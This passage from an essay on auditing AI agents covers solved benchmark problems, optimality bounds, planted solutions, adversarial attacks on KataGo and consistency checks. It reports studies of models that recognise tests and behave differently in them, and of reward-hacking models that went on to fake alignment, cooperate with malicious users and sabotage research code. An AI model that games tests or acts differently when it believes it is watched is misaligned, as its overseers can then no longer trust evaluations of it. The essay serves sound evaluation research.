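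In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 records of conversations and agent sessions to 12 models. Of these records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model questions such as whether somebody needed the result. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

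These figures measure what models can do when asked, which they may never do unprompted during a task. The real records came from public collections, which probably differ from most companies' traffic. The style of the model that wrote a record also influenced the ratings.

Checking whether models mention being tested is not a good substitute. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal activity they could read. In each model, some part of that activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test prompts gave no hint that it was being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would.

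A model can also behave differently in tests than in use without mentioning testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a program expects, more often in tests than in use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. A gap of 7.0 percent between test and use remained in one model, and 65.3 percent in another. Because the researchers trained this habit deliberately, the result shows that such a gap can exist without being mentioned, but not how common it is.

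Ordinary models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The best evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers weakened internal features connected with suspicion of a test, harmful actions became more likely in some cases. A talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the same pattern. But some of those features responded to fake or suspicious content in general, so weakening them may have affected more than the model's belief about being tested.

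Other findings are less alarming. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise, and another in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. So a high score from Li and colleagues doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in use. But an auditor can't assume that the model behaves the same, and Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that refused to assess one leading model because the model so often remarked on being tested.

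The direction of the effect isn't obvious either. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model which detects a test may try to pass it, or may agree more readily to harmful requests because nothing seems to be at stake. So whether an agent cheats at a text game may not predict whether it will be honest with a customer's accounts.

Solved problems are especially likely to make a model suspect a test, since people rarely have a practical reason to ask an AI agent to solve a puzzle like Tower of Hanoi. A more realistic setting may not help much. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, implausible tasks make models more suspicious than unrealistic scenarios do. An auditor might therefore do better to choose a solved problem with a practical use, such as saving energy on a train journey, than to describe Tower of Hanoi as a warehouse job.

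### Answers that the model already knows

A language model's training data may also include the solution. Many textbooks and web pages give the shortest way to solve Tower of Hanoi and the binary rule for Nim, and models are trained on such text. A perfect score may then show only that the model has memorized the answer, which doesn't help on a problem that nobody has solved.

The remedy is to change the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. In Nim with piles of 3, 4 and 5, the only winning move is to reduce the pile of 3 to 1. Now add a rule that nobody may take more than two counters at a time. The old move is still legal, but it loses. The winning moves are to take one counter from the pile of 5 or two from the pile of 4. (With this limit, a player should replace each pile by its remainder after division by 3 and then apply the binary rule to the remainders.)

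A model that finds the winning move in the ordinary game and plays the same move in the altered one is probably reciting. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the mistake, because a random player would find a winning move one time in three in the altered game, compared with one in twelve in the ordinary one. A model that gets both right may have worked out the answer or may remember the more general rule, which is also in textbooks. Remembering the rule is good enough for many purposes, since an engineer who looks up the right formula still gets the right result. But success that may come from memory is poor evidence of how the model would do on tasks for which no formula exists.

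Using models trained before a test was published offers another protection. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on models whose main training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so that training could not have included descriptions of them. The training of any later model might have. A test with a famous optimum has already lost this protection, so auditors need to generate new versions and compute a new optimum for each. This is easier with small problems, because the computation takes seconds.

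Recall is much less of a concern for agents that learned only by trial and error in a simulator, such as a tram agent, because their training did not include papers on optimal control.

### An objective taken as given

All these tests start with an objective that someone has already written down. The proof of the least-energy train journey, for example, does not establish whether passengers would prefer a faster train. An agent that closes the gap to the optimum on such a problem has shown that it can optimise a stated objective, but its score does not show whether another task's stated objective is the right one.

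Even when a simulator gives exact scores, people can disagree about which score measures the intended objective. In one of Pan and colleagues' environments, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The written reward favored low medical risk, while the "true" reward favored low total cost, including emergency visits, for a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin and raised the total cost, so the researchers counted this as misalignment. At their prices, an emergency visit costs about as much as 4,200 units of insulin. A patient with generous insurance would presumably prefer the larger network, and a doctor might too.

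Outside a simulator, the true reward is often unavailable. Pan and colleagues point out that in traffic control or epidemic response, people may observe it only occasionally or never. An auditor then can't separate design loss from execution loss and has to use a substitute for the optimum, such as human judgement.

A good result on a solved problem may even be a warning, because an agent that gets very close to the optimum of any reward it is given will also get close to the optimum of a bad one. The networks that stopped the merging car were the more capable ones, and a test of optimising skill alone would have ranked them first.

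### What a failure shows

Despite these gaps in the argument, solved problems can still reveal something about real work, because a conclusion drawn from a failure needs much less support than one drawn from a pass. If a developer claims that an agent always follows explicit rules, one run in which it clearly breaks a rule refutes the claim, provided the test was fair. It doesn't matter that the task was small or artificial, or that the agent suspected a test, because the claim covers all tasks. An exact score helps because it leaves little room to argue about whether the agent failed.

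If an agent can't carry out a known method for a few hundred moves, that failure refutes the general claim that it can carry out any method reliably. It doesn't show that the agent will fail at everything harder, since programs that play chess superbly may learn Nim badly.

To predict trouble elsewhere, an auditor needs evidence that the fault spreads, and there is some evidence of this for reward hacking. The best-known result comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic and Redwood Research, whose paper is quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. At the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research,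 including the code for the study itself, though nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable worked much better. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to the other misbehaviour. Without that permission, the model had apparently picked up a habit of doing things it took to be forbidden, and this habit spread beyond cheating. An auditor who finds an exploit should therefore check whether the instructions prohibited it. A model that uses a bug in a game after being clearly told not to is more worrying than one that was given no such instruction.

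Cheating also spread in smaller experiments. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to cheat at the arithmetic game went on to cheat on ordinary programming problems, for example by copying expected answers from the visible tests. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four small games with deliberate loopholes. Models that learned to exploit one loophole often found others more quickly, and models trained on their output learned to exploit loopholes too. In one of the games, models learned to behave safely when a prompt was written in the style of a test and unsafely when it wasn't. The third premise failed there because of ordinary training on a misleading pattern.

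All of these agents learned to cheat in training, which changed their weights. Only seeing a cheat seems to affect an agent less permanently. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Cheating on a solved problem is therefore stronger evidence that an agent will cheat on other problems if training rewarded the cheat than if the agent had just read about it.

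### What a pass shows

A pass also refutes a claim, though a weaker one, that the agent can't do the task at all. An agent that drives a train within 1 percent of the optimum can drive that train, whatever doubts remain about other tasks.

Passing the test gives only limited assurance that the agent will behave well elsewhere. For that to follow, the agent must have passed because of how it generally behaves, not because it remembered the answer, recognised that it was being tested or failed to think of the exploit. The test must also contain whatever would cause trouble in the real task, and the objective set for the real task must be right.

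Even if all of that is true, the number of runs sets a limit. Take the best result in Vaid's study, in which Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view. If the true rate of cheating is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a result is

(1 − p)⁸⁴

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3.5 percent. The result therefore rules out, at the usual standard of evidence, any rate above 3.5 percent. A rate of 1 percent would produce a clean record 43 percent of the time, and over a million similar tasks it would mean 10,000 cheats. The real limit is probably looser, because most of Vaid's experiments ran 14 problems six times each, and repeated runs of one problem are hardly independent. More runs would tighten it, but only for programming problems with one faulty test.

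## Measuring agents when the optimum is unknown

Suppose a delivery agent plans a round trip of 105 km and nobody has worked out the shortest route. An auditor can't calculate the agent's optimality gap, but may be able to prove that no route is shorter than 98 km. The agent's route is then at most 7 km, or 7.1 percent, longer than the optimum. Other methods can prove that an agent has made a mistake even when the right answer is unknown.

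### Bounds from an easier problem

A bound like the 98 km usually comes from a *relaxation*, which is the same problem with a rule removed. Every solution to the original problem is still allowed, so the best relaxed solution is at least as good as the best real one. Every stop on a round trip, for example, has one road leading in and one leading out. The auditor can ignore the rule that the roads must form a single trip, add the lengths of the two shortest roads at each stop, and halve the total because a trip's roads are each counted at both ends. If the total before halving is 196 km, no round trip can be shorter than 98 km.

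The roads picked this way may form several separate loops. If they do, no real route is as short as 98 km, and the 105 km route could be optimal.

If a better route than the agent's is known, the agent's gap from the optimum is at least the difference between the two routes. *FrontierCO* (2025), a benchmark for learned solvers of routing and similar problems, supplies the best solution known for each test case. Some of the programs that produced these solutions can prove them optimal, while others find good solutions without being able to prove that they are optimal.

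An auditor can often get a tighter bound by penalizing violations of a rule than by removing the rule. This is *Lagrangian relaxation*, and finding the penalty rate that gives the tightest bound is the *dual* problem. On the 40 km railway line from earlier, the train must arrive within 2,210 seconds. The auditor could let it arrive at any time, but add 0.10 J/kg to its energy for each second late and subtract the same for each second early. The lowest possible total is then 646 J/kg, from a run that uses 547 J/kg and arrives 993 seconds late, which adds 99 J/kg. A run that arrives on time has nothing added to its energy, so it must use at least 646 J/kg.

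By this bound, the steady driver's 826 J/kg is at most 28 percent above the optimum. With a penalty of 0.32, the best run arrives exactly on time and the bound rises to the true optimum of 729, which puts the steady driver 13 percent above it. Every penalty gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a looser one. In problems made up of yes-or-no choices, such as which roads to use, even the best penalty may leave a gap between the bound and the optimum.

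### Bounds when chance matters

Many agents have to act before they know what will happen. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, showed how to bound the return in such problems by letting the agent see the future. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) describes the basic procedure. The auditor simulates the chance events of a run, works out the best actions for someone who knew them in advance, and repeats this many times. Apart from a small sampling error, the average of these best returns is an upper bound on the average return of any agent without foresight.

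The bound can be very loose. In the two-pull bandit game described earlier, option A pays 55 percent of the time, option B has an unknown rate, and the best strategy earns 1.108 on average. A player who could see every payout in advance would collect 1 whenever either option was about to pay, which happens on 77.5 percent of pulls. That gives a bound of 1.55 over the two pulls, 40 percent above the true optimum. In *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, Balseiro and Brown (2019) identify this as a general limitation, since knowing the future is quite valuable in many problems.

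Brown and colleagues therefore charge the player a penalty for using foresight. The penalty must average zero for anyone who has none, so that it doesn't change what an ordinary player can earn. In the two-pull game, the auditor could charge the difference between each actual payout and the payout that an ordinary player would expect from the record so far. The player now gains nothing by foreseeing a lucky payout. Foresight still helps in one way, because it reveals whether a first try of B will succeed and so raise B's expected payout to 0.667:

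- If it will succeed, the player takes B twice, for 0.5 + 0.667 = 1.167.
- If it will fail, the player takes A twice, for 1.10.

Both cases are equally likely, so the bound is 1.133, only 2.3 percent above the optimum.

A penalty that also covered changes in the best expected future return would make the bound exact. Calculating it requires the true optimal values, which the auditor lacks, but they can be estimated. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) proves for a broad class of problems that any estimate gives a valid bound, which is exact if the estimate is correct. Brown and colleagues obtained tight bounds with relatively little extra computation for managing inventory when demand is unknown and changing, and for pricing financial options.

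All of this needs a reliable model of the chance events. An auditor can get one when the agent acts in a simulator, but not when it answers customers' emails.

### Smaller problems and planted solutions

Another approach is to shrink the task until a computer can solve it. Twenty yes-or-no choices give about a million combinations, all of which a computer can check, while 60 give more than 10¹⁸. The auditor can solve the task at several small sizes, measure the agent's gap from the optimum at each, and see whether the gap grows with size.

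Extrapolating the trend is risky, because failures may appear only in larger versions, as they did for the Nim agent. A gap on a small version proves that the agent is suboptimal there, but finding no gap is only weak evidence that it is optimal on the full task.

An auditor can build large problems with known answers by choosing a solution first and then constructing a problem for which it is optimal, which *Benchmarking Adiabatic Quantum Optimization for Complex Network Analysis* (2016) calls *planting* a solution. In 3-SAT, for example, a solver must set many variables to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" holds if at least one of its three parts is true. The auditor picks a hidden setting of the variables, writes random clauses and discards any that the setting breaks. The remaining problem is guaranteed to have a solution,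 however large it is.

*Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (2026) uses multiplication to plant solutions. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is easy, but recovering two factors from their product is much harder when the numbers are large. The paper turns the steps of the multiplication, including the carried digits, into a SAT problem whose answer the auditor already has.

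*SailSearch* (2026) tested existing solvers on the task of picking as many points in a network as possible without picking two that are joined. Thirteen solver configurations made 154 eight-hour runs on nine networks with planted optima, and every run fell short of the optimum. On the seven largest networks, the best results missed it by 5 to 15 points. Increasing the time from two hours to eight improved the best result on only three of the nine networks, by at most two points. Without the planted optima, a reader could easily have mistaken scores that had almost stopped rising for optimal ones.

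These were conventional solvers, not learned agents, but the lesson applies to both. The solvers with the smallest average shortfalls were within 1.5 percent of the optimum on the largest networks, so they performed well even though they were suboptimal.

A planted solution can leave traces that make a problem easier than it looks. In the 3-SAT method above, a random clause has eight equally likely patterns of right and wrong parts, and the auditor discards only the one with all three wrong. The remaining seven patterns contain 21 parts, of which 12 agree with the hidden setting, or 57 percent instead of 50. With enough clauses, a solver could find the answer by giving each variable the value that most of its clauses favour. An auditor can remove the trace by including more clauses in which the hidden setting makes only one part right.

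*Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers* (2026) notes that one standard construction places the optimum where every variable is zero, so a solver that happened to start there would get a perfect score without searching. Of its 180 main test problems, the study established the optimum for 90 by checking every combination, for 36 by construction or analysis, and for 53 with an exact solver. For the remaining problem, it had only a best known value.

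Even without traces, a planted problem may differ from the agent's real work. For example, few delivery areas look like random networks built around a hidden route.

### Solved cases mixed into real work

An auditor can measure an agent's performance on real work by mixing in cases with known answers. For example, a company that uses an agent to check invoices could include some that accountants have already checked thoroughly. If the agent gets 300 such cases right and its failures are independent, its failure rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the same calculation applied earlier to 84 clean runs, since (1 − 0.0099)³⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. (A two-sided interval, which many papers report, gives a limit of 1.2 percent.) One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

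The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are a fair sample of the work. People tend to have answers to the easier cases, so this assumption often fails. Suppose 20 percent of the invoices are so complicated that the accountants never settle them, and all 300 test cases come from the other 80 percent. The agent could fail on every complicated invoice and still have a perfect record, so its overall failure rate could be as high as

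0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8 percent

Drawing the sample first and then paying experts to solve those cases is safer. If they settle 290 of 300 random cases and the agent gets all of those right, a cautious analysis counts the other ten as failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 5.6 percent, which is higher than 1 percent but better supported.

The agent must also be unable to distinguish the test cases from the rest, which is hard to guarantee for language models that recognise tests. Using genuine cases helps because the auditor can choose them after the agent has finished, so nothing marks them as tests while the agent is working.

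### Searching for an opponent that wins

Testing on random cases rarely reveals a weakness that appears in one situation in a million. An auditor can instead train a second agent to find such a situation. The best-studied target is KataGo, an open-source program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is normally far stronger than any human.

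Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's internals. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training with 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo, it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search.

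When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, a new attacker found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This *cyclic* attacker took less than 14 percent as much compute to train as KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The attacker loses to amateurs, but human experts have copied its strategy and beaten several top programs.

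Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made examples of cyclic positions to its training. The researchers also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new attacker. Finally, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The two kinds of extra training worked well against the attacks they had covered, but new attackers broke all three defences:

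| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. A different attacker, which doesn't use rings, also beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at 512 positions per move. Its "gift attack" gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

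*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining a transformer with the older design significantly lowered a cyclic attacker's average success rate, from 70.44 percent. However, that attacker was built against other programs. Tseng and colleagues' defences also worked against existing attackers but failed against new ones, so the new network needs to be tested against an attacker trained on it.

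An attacker's win rate is a lower limit on how often its target can be beaten, because the best possible attacker would win at least as often. The rate depends on both the attacker and the target. At 65,536 positions per move, the December version of KataGo lost 27 percent of its games to an attacker, and a version with more defensive training lost 56 percent. The researchers had trained a better attacker by then, so the defensive training probably hadn't made KataGo weaker.

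For the same reason, an unsuccessful attack can't prove that a program is safe. One attacker trained against the nine-round version stopped improving with a win rate of 4 percent at 4,096 positions per move. Another attacker beat the same version in 42 percent of games at sixteen times as much search, so an auditor who had only the first result might have wrongly called the program nearly secure. After a failed attack, an auditor can report only how much effort went into it.

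In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, also beat KataGo, winning their match 2–1, according to now財經's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. In the deciding game, Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18.5 points and an estimated 99 percent chance of winning at the start, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won that game by 11.5 points. Even a perfect player might have lost from KataGo's starting position, so the result doesn't prove that KataGo made a mistake.

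If the scoring of an even game rules out draws, one colour must have a winning strategy, so a program that loses with both colours has made a mistake in at least one game. A single defeat doesn't prove a mistake, because nobody knows which colour wins with perfect play.

In August, Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap (ifeng, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks are consistent with the earlier attacks, but they aren't a measured win rate, so it is unclear how often current versions of KataGo lose to a determined attacker.

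### Answers that contradict each other

An auditor can sometimes prove that an agent made an error, without any bound or reference solution, by giving it related problems. Suppose the delivery agent's 105 km route serves 200 stops. The auditor adds one stop, and the agent returns a 103 km route for all 201. The first route was then at least 2 km too long, because the driver could have followed the second one and driven past the extra stop.

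Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The auditor finds inputs whose right answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the agent's answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong, although the auditor can't tell which from the check alone.

They tested Leela Chess Zero, the chess program from the endgame study, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the correct rating. Yet in 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, and in 0.09 percent by more than 0.5. The check also gives a minimum size for the error, because when two ratings that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one of them must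 be wrong by at least 0.25.

Eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no contradictions doesn't rule out errors.

Language models' forecasts contained many more contradictions. For 10.9 percent of questions, GPT-4 gave an event and its opposite probabilities that added up to less than 80 percent or more than 120 percent. In 58.8 percent of cases, it largely violated Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. In a test on bail decisions, for 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 refused bail at first but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

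Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. If a forecaster gives both main parties a 60 percent chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays a dollar if that party wins. At most one ticket will pay, so the trader is certain to make at least 20 cents. The paper uses a more elaborate market, in which small contradictions yield very little. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the tests on an event and its opposite.

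Consistency may help estimate forecasters' accuracy when the answers won't be known for years. Among the forecasters tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 for the ten checks combined. The correlations for individual checks varied widely. A check on conditional probabilities reached 0.92 on one set of questions, while the check on opposites had a negative correlation on another. Part of the relationship arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

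Consistency can also stop being a sign of accuracy when developers aim for it directly. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes several of the checks, though its answers contain no information about the outcomes. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or pass the other checks. Training for accuracy seems to work better, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which rewarding correct forecasts also reduced contradictions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) improved both accuracy and consistency by having a model forecast a group of related questions before reconciling its answers.

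Newer models still give inconsistent answers, though some are much more consistent than others. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability each of seven models gave for an event matched the one implied by its answers about the event's possible causes or circumstances. Two models were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average. Others had errors that persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers wouldn't remove them.

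### What each method can prove

| Method | What a failure proves | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from an easier problem | Nothing, if the result is merely far from the bound, because the bound may be loose | The result is within a known distance of the optimum for that case |
| Smaller version, solved exactly | The agent is suboptimal at that size | The agent is optimal in the small cases tested |
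| Planted solution | The agent missed a better solution that certainly exists | The agent found the optimum in that case, perhaps by using traces of the planting |
| Solved cases mixed into real work | The agent makes mistakes in cases of that kind | After 300 correct cases, the failure rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, if the sample is fair and the agent can't recognise it |
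| Search for a winning opponent or harmful input | The agent is at least as weak as the attack shows | That attack, with that much effort, found nothing |
| Consistency check | At least one of the answers is wrong | The answers agree, but all of them may be wrong |
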